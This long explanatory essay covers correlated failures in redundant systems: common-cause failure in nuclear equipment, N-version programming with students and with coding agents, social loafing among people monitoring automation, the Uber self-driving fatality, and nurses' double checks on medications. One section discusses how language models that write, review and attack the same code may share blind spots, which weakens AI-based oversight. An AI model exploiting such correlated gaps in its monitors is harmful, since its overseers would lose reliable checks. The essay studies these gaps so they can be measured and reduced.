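Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, break down the share of failures that are common-cause by type of cause. For causes internal to a component, such as wear, the share is about half the overall average. For errors in design, manufacture or installation it is 40–80% above average, and for environmental causes it is two to three times the average. For human errors, including bad maintenance, it is slightly below average, but it can be above average for particular components. When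 motor-driven pumps fail to start, the share is 1.9% for human errors and 1.1% overall.

 

The database excludes some shared failures. If two pumps stop because their common power supply has failed, analysts model that separately, since the cause lies outside the pumps. A plant whose pumps share a supply will therefore lose both more often than the table's figures would indicate. The figures describe hardware, and Ma and colleagues report that the laboratory is still exploring whether operating experience can support similar estimates for digital control systems, where redundant channels may run the same software.

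### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee modeled N-version programming, which takes a majority vote among separately written programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To do this, it evaluated fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and returned 241 yes-or-no results. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult any reference book.

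Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Each student's program got a different set of 200, so that the entrance test wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed a case if any of its 241 results differed.

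The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when fewer than one would be expected under independence, and eight failed together on two cases. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from Irvine failed on all of them.

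Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

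Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, which is the mechanism in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also raised the possibility that compilers and testing remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the ones programmers share. They didn't blame the specification for the shared failures, because an earlier experiment had already helped to debug it.

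### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the result.

The critics said the students had followed a casual process, without the strict rules that N-version programming requires. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's published method. Their programmers were isolated in the same way as UCLA's, and some were 3,000 miles apart.

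Another complaint was that 200 test cases were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that these were only an entrance check, run after the students had done their own testing. The versions failed on 0.07% of cases on average, whereas programs in an earlier UCLA experiment had failed on 27%. Knight and Leveson conceded, however, that the UCLA cases may have been chosen to be difficult.

The critics also called the problem too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 for a later UCLA study. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were small by industry standards, and that the UCLA specification was long because it dictated algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less room to differ.

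Finally, the critics said that UCLA had obtained different results, finding only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. But voting fails when versions fail on the same input, even if their faults differ, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that UCLA had tested for this. In their own data, the cosine mistake appeared in four programs but made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times, while faults that looked unrelated often made programs fail together.

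I think the reply wins on the narrow question of independence.

 

The NASA-led study, whose team included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. The objection about scale still has some merit, because Knight and Leveson studied one short program and said from the start that their result might not apply to other programs.

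### Voting still helped

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single version failed on an average of about 700 cases per million. A majority vote among three versions cut that to about 40, a factor of roughly 17. If the 27 versions had failed independently, three-way voting would have left about 1 failure per million. In the NASA study, voting cut failures from about 6,000 per million to about 200, a factor of roughly 30.

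In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case entrance test. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, they used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and across several tools.

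Ron and colleagues also took majority votes within every possible group of three programs. The votes failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. Most of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. About two thirds of the groups never failed, and nearly all the others failed on roughly the same 419 cases, presumably because two of their three members had made the circle mistake.

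*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader study of 224 programming problems, five languages and twelve models, most of them small or already dated. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Those groups were still more reliable overall, at 94%, probably because the strongest models contributed more of the programs that passed the entrance tests.

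### What engineers do about shared causes

One response is to make the redundant parts different. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose slat and flap controls run two different programs on different microprocessors. If the programs' outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. These designs only need to detect an error, because a train can stop safely. Detection alone would not be enough for a rocket in flight, which cannot stop safely.

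The experiments suggest that mixing models helps more than mixing programming languages or prompting styles. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, mixing models raised the share of the possible gain from 24% to 44% for groups of five. Mixing programming languages raised it from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompting styles from 42% to 44%. Ron and colleagues likewise found that changing the language often didn't change which cases failed. Of 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

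No experiment can show that diversity makes software reliable enough for the most critical uses. In practice, US aviation rules allow critical systems about one failure in a billion hours of operation, or more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for independence aren't strong enough to take it as given.

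Physical separation protects against fires, floods and other local events. The high common share for environmental causes suggests that separation could prevent many failures, but its benefit is harder to measure. Ma and colleagues say that engineers believe equipment in different reactor units at one site is less likely to fail together than equipment within a unit. The laboratory has planned a study to measure this. Distance helps only if it removes the shared cause. For example, two intake screens at opposite ends of a building can still clog with the same seaweed.

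Engineers can also search for shared causes directly. No one had tested Ariane 5's inertial units against the rocket's own trajectory, partly because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification. The full flight simulations used software stand-ins instead of the real units. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, from ESA, calls for complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible, and for sensors that keep sending their best estimates instead of shutting down.

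Such tests work when someone thinks to include the condition that matters, but a tester may overlook the same awkward case as the programmers. In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson with eight program versions, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

Nuclear plants have become better at preventing common-cause failures. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. The average share of failures that disable both units of a pair also halved, from 4% in data for 1991–2005 to 2% in data for 1997–2015. These figures don't distinguish between the effects of better design, separation, testing and maintenance.

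### When models write, defend and test the same software

Language models now write code, review it for security flaws and attack it to find weaknesses. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that using related models for all three jobs repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment "under less favourable conditions". The students in that experiment had only similar training in common, whereas the models may share training data, base models and safety training. The models that review and test the code may therefore miss the same flaws as the model that wrote it, even if they come from different companies.

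Ghanem reports no new experiment and calls the claim about all three roles a hypothesis. The closest evidence in the article comes from two teams, Ron and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues, who compared programs that do the same job. Neither team measured whether a model that writes a flaw also misses it when reviewing. Reviewing is a different task from writing, so a model might notice a mistake in finished code that it often makes when writing.

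The article does propose a way to find out. It takes a reviewer's miss rate on flaws that the writing model produced and divides it by the reviewer's miss rate on flaws planted independently. If a reviewer misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, this *coincident-failure ratio* is 3. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. A high ratio wouldn't prove that shared training is the cause, because the flaws a capable model leaves in its code may be harder to spot than planted ones. Ghanem's proposed protocol can help separate these explanations because it compares reviewers related to the writer with reviewers from other vendors and with conventional analysis tools.

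Ghanem prefers conventional tools and formal proofs wherever they apply, because they don't share a language model's tendency to make certain mistakes. For example, a test that computed the smallest enclosing circle correctly would catch the circle mistake, however many models had made it. But a tool can only check a program against the requirement it is given. If that requirement is wrong, as when the Ariane specification left out the new rocket's trajectory, the program can pass every check and still fail in use.

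## Do two people watching an automated system catch more than one?

A person who knows that a colleague is watching the same system may watch it less closely, whereas a pump runs the same way with or without a spare. Two people then catch less than the multiplication rule predicts, even if they have no blind spots in common. Psychologists have tested this with simulated cockpits, control rooms and inspection lines, and in several experiments two people did not do detectably better than one.

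### Why good automation gets little attention

*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it seldom fails. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash, reviews the research on this. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving a system makes its operator more likely to miss the failures that remain.

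In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka measured how large the effect can be. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced all but six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They also underestimated how reliable the aid was, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

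Complacency affects people who work alone, and social loafing adds to it when others share the task. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) draws on the psychologists Karau and Williams' theory that people work at a shared task only as far as they expect their effort to affect an outcome they value.

People who monitor a system that is nearly always right have little reason to expect their care to change the outcome. Suppose 1 payment in 200 is bad, and the rule layer and the AI judge together stop 90% of the bad ones. About 1 in 2,000 of the payments that reach the clerk is bad. If a second clerk watches the same screen and catches 90% of those, the first clerk's care changes the outcome about once in 20,000 payments. Even a conscientious clerk could notice, after a few months, that careful reading almost never makes a difference.

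### Crews and solo pilots

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice an event that the automation didn't announce. A commission error is following the automation when other instruments contradict it.

In the NASA study, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in crews of two, all with the automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and having a second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If each person had missed about 31% of the unannounced events and crew members' misses had been unrelated, a crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews and 48 individuals,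 an improvement that large would probably have been statistically significant.

The reason the crews did no better is less clear. The pilot steered and pressed all the response buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor and worked through 75 multiplication problems. The co-pilots may have loafed, but they may also have been busy, or noticed something and kept quiet. As Cymek and colleagues point out, nobody measured how much each person monitored.

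Skitka's team also tried several remedies. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand obeyed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction didn't reduce these errors significantly, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. None of the remedies reduced omission errors. Printing "please check carefully" above an AI agent's proposed payments would probably not help much either.

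### Counting the checks

To separate loafing from other explanations, experimenters need to see what each person does. A group at the Technical University of Berlin built a simulated chemical plant that recorded every click. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel found that people who believed they shared the monitoring with a partner checked the automation less and were more likely to miss its failures than people working alone. But people working alone checked almost everything, which left little room for a pair to do better.

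The 2016 experiment by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey allowed that comparison. Thirty-six people, all but one of them students, ran the plant for about 48 minutes. They did sums to order chemicals, worked valves in the right order to exchange coolant, and monitored an automated controller. The controller displayed its diagnosis of a reaction chamber and its planned action 144 times. A full check required opening two readings, and participants had five seconds to start it.

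Some participants worked alone. The experimenters introduced the others to each other in pairs and told them that partners shared responsibility for the monitoring and that only the team's result would count. In fact, each person worked separately, and the experimenters later combined the partners' records, counting an occasion as checked if either partner had checked it fully.

| | Full checks, out of 144 |
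|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person who believed a partner was also checking | 85 |
| The two partners' checks combined | 125 |

The drop from 112 to 85 was statistically significant. The difference between 125 and 112 was not.

These figures also show that the second person added less than they could have because each partner made fewer checks, not because both tended to skip the same occasions. If two people had each made 112 checks and skipped occasions independently, together they would have covered about 137. On the same assumption, two people who each made 85 checks would have covered about 120, close to the 125 observed.

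Cymek and colleagues conclude that redundancy did not make the system more reliable, but a non-significant result cannot support a claim that strong. On average, people working alone left 32 occasions unchecked and pairs left 19. The difference may be chance in a sample this small, or it may be a real reduction of 40%. The automation also never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked it, not how many failures they caught.

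Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first eight minutes. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more, while people with a partner checked slightly less. The two groups reported similar motivation afterwards, so a staff survey might not reveal this decline.

### Judged together or one by one

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two experiments in which the automation failed and varied whether partners expected to be judged individually. Partners who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. Partners who expected individual feedback after the session checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their teams did better than a single person.

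A 25% loss does more damage when the people are good at the job. Suppose a clerk working alone catches 90% of bad invoices. If working in a pair cuts that by a quarter, each clerk catches 67.5%, and if their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 10.6%, slightly more than the 10% one clerk would miss alone. If a clerk working alone catches only half, each partner catches 37.5%, but together they catch 61%, so the second clerk still helps. The second clerk stops helping once a clerk working alone catches about 89%, or less if the two tend to miss the same invoices. The political scientist Scott Sagan has warned of a similar effect among guards at nuclear sites.

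The 2013 experiment also included a group that expected individual feedback, and this expectation reduced loafing too. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) found a related result in a routine error-checking task. A redundant system could clarify or obscure people's accountability, depending on the system's status, and accountability could increase both accuracy and time spent on the task.

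Accountability had a less clear effect on professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots in simulated flights automation problems like those airline crews face. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Telling people that they are responsible probably has less effect than a score they expect to see.

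### Checking after someone else has checked

Partners in the chemical plant experiments worked at the same time. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey studied people who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, like the overseers in the invoice example. When people in the second position saw that the first checker made almost no errors, they checked less and less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

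Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, attribute this to the second checker being able to see how well the first was doing, and therefore how little another check would add. If they are right, an independent check should suffer less, because it hides the first checker's results. The protection would be incomplete, because someone who has worked with a careful colleague for years knows that the colleague is usually right, even without seeing the latest results.

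Their own experiment replaced the first checker with a robot arm. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, which let the experimenters record where each student looked and for how long. One group received boards on which the robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session but left out 5 of 24 defects in the last quarter. The other group searched the same images without marks.

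Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each board and took equally long. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. A manager who measures how long a clerk keeps each invoice open could therefore fail to notice that the clerk isn't reading them carefully.

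The evidence for this difference is thin. The reported p-value of .029 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .06. The difference may also have an explanation other than loafing. The students working alone found defects throughout the session, whereas those working with the robot went more than an hour without a defect that it hadn't already marked. They may have stopped expecting it to miss any, as they might with any reliable tool. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use the term *algorithmic loafing* for mindlessly following a machine's recommendations, which covers both explanations (*Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*).

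The robot and the student together also did far better than a student alone. Students working alone missed about 19 of the 96 defects. The robot missed five, and the student who followed it missed fewer than two of those (assuming the student left the robot's correct marks in place). If the students who followed the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, they would have missed fewer than one. Reduced attention roughly doubled the number of defects missed by both, but the students still caught two thirds of the defects the robot missed.

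### When partners talk

Partners in the Berlin experiments could not talk to each other. In *Why are four eyes better than two?*, Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) asked students to proofread ten pages containing 20 misprints, either alone or in pairs who shared one copy and discussed what they found. On average, the pairs found 9.9 misprints and the individuals found 6.3.

Nihei and colleagues argue that pairs who discussed their reading found more misprints than two separate readers would have, but they had no pairs of separate readers to compare. Two individuals at this level, reading separately, would have found about 10.6 misprints between them if their misses were unrelated. Real readers' misses overlap, so they would have found somewhat fewer. The discussing pairs also took half as long again, which raises the total labour from about 36 minutes to 55.

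Discussion did change which misprints people found. Readers who follow the meaning of a text tend to correct garbled words in their heads without noticing them. Individuals found 2.4 of the 10 garbled words, and pairs found 5.6, well above the 4.3 expected from two separate readers. Pairs found 4.4 of the misprints that only context reveals, fewer than the 6.2 expected from two separate readers. Talking seems to have made the pairs read less for meaning, which would explain both results. Proofreading also differs from monitoring reliable automation, because the text averaged two misprints a page and the pairs kept finding errors.

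### The second seat in Uber's test cars

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. At first, each car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, watching the road and ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and noting unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs into one. It had installed a tablet that simplified note-taking, and it could run more cars with one person in each.

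On 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The automated system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator, who had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

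NTSB also concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy when it removed the second operator. A second person might have seen the danger and acted, and might have reminded the first of her duties. The remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The one in the passenger seat still took notes but was now also explicitly required to act as a "redundant monitor" of the road and the automation.

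A second person might not have saved the pedestrian's life. Under the old arrangement, that person worked mainly on a laptop and might have been looking at it just before the crash. The laboratory results give no reason to assume that both people would have been watching the road. A colleague in the next seat might have helped in another way, by discouraging the operator from watching television during the shift. Supervisors could have had some of the same effect by regularly reviewing video from the car's inward-facing camera, but Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed it.

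Other protections were missing as well. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, to avoid radar interference. Uber's software waited one second after detecting an emergency before braking, and then would not brake hard if that could only soften the crash, not prevent it. After the crash, Uber changed both features, cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour and installed an alarm that sounds when the driver looks away for several seconds. With so many changes at once, we couldn't tell from a better safety record afterwards how much the second person contributed. The earlier records don't help much either, because the period in which Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, April 2017 to February 2018, includes months with two people in the car and months with one.

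### Keeping both people watching

Most of the laboratory participants were students, who worked for an hour or two at a job they would never do again. This could bias the results in either direction. Professionals have more training and more to lose, but people in a laboratory know they are being studied, which tends to keep them alert. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek expects a greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and says that only tests with skilled workers in real workplaces can show how large the problem is. In a companion study to Skitka's crew experiment, professional pilots flying in pairs also made automation errors, but the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

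The best-supported remedy is to make each person's results visible. Two of the Berlin studies, from 2013 and 2018, tested whether expecting individual feedback helps, and both found that it does. With the two clerks, the company would record each one's verdict separately and tell each how many bad invoices they caught and missed. The robot experiment suggests that time spent and pages opened are poor substitutes for these counts. But bad invoices are so rare that a clerk might wait months for a meaningful score unless the company plants test cases.

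These experiments give less direct support for hiding the first checker's verdict. The idea follows from the explanation of why people in the second position eased off, and hiding the verdict also guards against confirmation bias. It takes more work, because the second person has to examine everything and can't concentrate on what the first one flagged.

Giving each person a named duty can increase effort at the expense of redundancy. According to research summarised by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, people loaf more when their contribution duplicates someone else's. If one clerk checks only bank details and the other only quantities, each has more reason to be careful because nobody else will catch the mistakes they miss, but those mistakes then go uncaught. Uber's revised arrangement kept some overlap, since both people were supposed to watch the road, and made the second person's duty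 an explicit part of the job. However, the new alarm tracked only the attention of the person in the driver's seat.

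## What do double checks in hospitals achieve?

Nurses have double-checked medications for decades, and medicine probably has the largest record of compulsory second checks in any field. In the best studies, outside observers counted the errors, so the results don't depend on staff reporting their own mistakes.

According to *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), American hospitals began double-checking medicines in the 1960s, borrowing the principle of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors on wards. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All 82 required a second check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, where it also guards against theft, and 78% required one for every medicine given to a child. Although 63% of the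 policies said the check must be independent, only 26% explained how to do it or why independence mattered. Halligan and colleagues suspect that the lists of drugs needing a second check grew because hospitals added a drug after a local error with it.

### What observers saw on the wards

Westbrook's team followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy required an independent check for most medicines. Observers recorded what each nurse gave and how it was checked. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared these records with the patients' charts. Apart from differences in timing, the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so the count includes slips that could do little harm.

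| | Second check required | Second check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Complete second checks | 3,332 | 416 |
| Independent second checks | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a second check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio, adjusted (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less likely with a second check, after allowing for 13 characteristics of the patient, the nurse and the situation.

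Where policy required a second check, nurses nearly always did one, but only 1.0% of doses got an independent check. Another 92.5% got a primed check, in which one nurse told the other something about what to expect. These checks were not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors. They took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each, or about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

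This result is too imprecise to confirm, as Westbrook claims, that double-checking as nurses actually do it has no safety benefit. Only 231 of the doses that required a second check went without a complete one, and some of those had a partial check. With such a small comparison group, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.21, a range that includes the 0.71 found for optional checks. But the study does show that a great many errors remained despite required checks.

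The better result for optional checks has several possible explanations. Nurses were more likely to ask for one when they weren't doing two things at once, and a nurse with a single task may make fewer errors anyway. The analysis allowed for multitasking, but not for things the observers didn't record, such as how careful a nurse generally is. But nurses with less than two years' experience also asked for more optional checks, perhaps because they were unsure of the dose. If those doses were more likely to be wrong to begin with, the odds ratio understates the benefit of the checks.

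Or the checks may have been better. A nurse who asks "does this dose look right to you?" points a colleague to a specific doubt, and a colleague who is asked only occasionally has a reason to think about the question. The difference was mostly in dose errors, with 17 per 100 doses when there was a second check and 29 when there wasn't. That fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Hospitals could test it by randomly assigning wards to leave second checks to the nurses' judgement.

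### Why nurses check together

The Sydney policy included step-by-step instructions and a flow chart, so vague rules can't be the whole reason independent checks are so rare. Many staff don't see the point of checking separately. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential and three quarters preferred to check together.

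Working conditions also interfere with double checks. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or shortened checks because of interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. In Sydney, nurses were less likely to do a required check when they used the electronic medication system, possibly because both nurses had to log in. In a survey by Halligan and colleagues, an English medication safety officer described how the first nurse can prime the second by asking "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" Only 4% of the 48 officers surveyed thought practice always matched policy.

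Reminders, training with feedback and barcode audits have raised compliance in some hospitals. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that studies often count a check as done if someone has documented it. A second nurse's signature doesn't prove that the nurse did the check. Similarly, an approval log shows that a clerk clicked to approve a payment, but not whether the clerk looked at the invoice first.

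Even when nurses carry out a double check, they can miss an error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff made while ordering or preparing a drug and could have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses went over the incorrect step together without noticing the error.

### Testing independent checks directly

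Since nurses on wards almost never check independently, Westbrook's team set up a simulation that required them to. The trial, published in March 2026, involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour sessions, two nurses gave sets of medicines that contained planted errors. Each nurse used both single checking and independent double-checking, in random order. The sessions covered 1,160 doses and offered 640 chances to catch an error.

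| Share of planted errors caught | Single check | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The overall gain was statistically significant, but it came entirely from the experienced nurses. For early-career nurses, the drop from 73.0% to 67.0% could easily be due to chance. But these nurses also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which is clearer evidence of a problem. They apparently relied on the colleague who would check after them, a form of social loafing.

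The experienced nurses' gain may look larger than it is. Working alone, they caught fewer errors than their junior colleagues, so they had more room to improve. If their low score was partly bad luck, some of the improvement was also due to chance.

If two nurses each catch 66.3% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they should catch 88.6%. The trial's double checks caught 77.7%. The second nurse therefore caught about a third of the errors that a single check would have missed, rather than the two thirds expected if the nurses' misses were unrelated.

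Reduced effort and overlapping errors can both produce such a shortfall. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect a planted error when working in pairs than when checking alone. If that applied equally to both nurses, each would catch about 60% of the errors, and the pair would catch about 84% if their misses were unrelated. The remaining gap of 6 percentage points would come from errors that both nurses tended to miss. On this rough estimate, reduced effort and overlapping errors contributed about equally to the shortfall, so having the nurses check separately could have removed only part of it.

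An independent double check also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines than a single check. The nurses overwhelmingly said they couldn't do these checks on a busy ward.

### When the second nurse helped more than expected

An earlier simulation had a more encouraging result. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to use either single or double checks while treating a simulated patient with sepsis. Pairs using single checks caught a wrong vial 54% of the time, and pairs using double checks caught it every time. For an incorrect weight-based dose, the rates were 9% and 33%.

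Both gains are larger than the multiplication rule predicts. Two unrelated checks, each catching errors at the single-check rate, would catch 79% of the wrong vials and 17% of the wrong doses. The groups were small (21 and 22 pairs), so chance may explain some of the difference. Conversation may also have helped, since a nurse with a vague doubt may be more willing to stop if a colleague shares it. But in some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a first nurse who had voiced a concern. Two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose.

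A second nurse was much better at catching wrong vials than wrong doses, possibly because anyone can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, while catching a wrong dose may require redoing the calculation. ISMP cites another simulation in which second nurses used checklists to look for wrong-patient errors. Nurses whose checklist included a specific instruction to verify the patient's identity caught 80% of the errors, compared with 15% for those whose checklist didn't. This improvement was far larger than the one from adding a second nurse in the Westbrook trial, although the tasks differed.

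The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) expects a second nurse to catch a colleague's momentary lapse more often than an error caused by a badly designed label, which could mislead both nurses. It recommends barcode scanning to confirm the drug, dose and patient, and says a second person may be the best defence against errors in programming an infusion pump. It advises hospitals to reserve independent checks for a few especially risky tasks.

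The organisation bases its case for these checks partly on a detection rate of 95%, taken from studies of pharmacy work. At that rate, a second check would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Nurses checking alone in the Westbrook trial detected 66% of errors, which would cut the same error rate only to 3.4%.

### What the wider record supports

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to significantly fewer errors, another found no such link, and the third measured only whether staff did the checks. None of the 13 examined harm to patients. The review concluded that there was too little evidence that double-checking worked better than single-checking.

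PSQH published a reply pointing out that all seven studies that compared errors with and without a double check found fewer errors with one. If double checks made no difference and the studies were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 128. But several of the studies had similar weaknesses, such as small samples and errors that staff reported themselves, so a shared bias could have pushed all seven results in the same direction.

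The benefit may also be real but small. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is about one fewer error for every 1,200 medicines, and the researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

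Some hospitals have tried dropping mandatory double checks. Westbrook describes an American children's intensive care unit that did so for high-risk medicines. Errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 children. This is reassuring, but 4,417 children may be too few to reveal a small rise in rare, serious errors. A larger test is under way in England. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year research programme, begun in January 2025, that will develop a safe way for one nurse to check medicines and then compare groups of wards or hospitals that adopt it at different times.

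Second checks of a doctor's judgement may work better than second checks of a drug label. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* summarises a randomised trial in which pairs of emergency physicians regularly cross-checked each other's cases. Adverse events fell significantly, mainly because near misses fell.

### Two readers for every mammogram

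Breast screening departments can keep two checkers apart much more easily than a ward can. Each reader looks at the same mammograms, at a separate time if necessary, and records whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes using two readers as the European standard, while one reader is the norm in the United States. Researchers can also find out later what the readers missed, because some women develop *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next scheduled screening.

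*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what the second reader added in 99,013 screenings where neither reader knew the other's decision. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, 616 of whom had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. This raised the number of cancers found by 13% and the number of recalls by 21%, with about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer.

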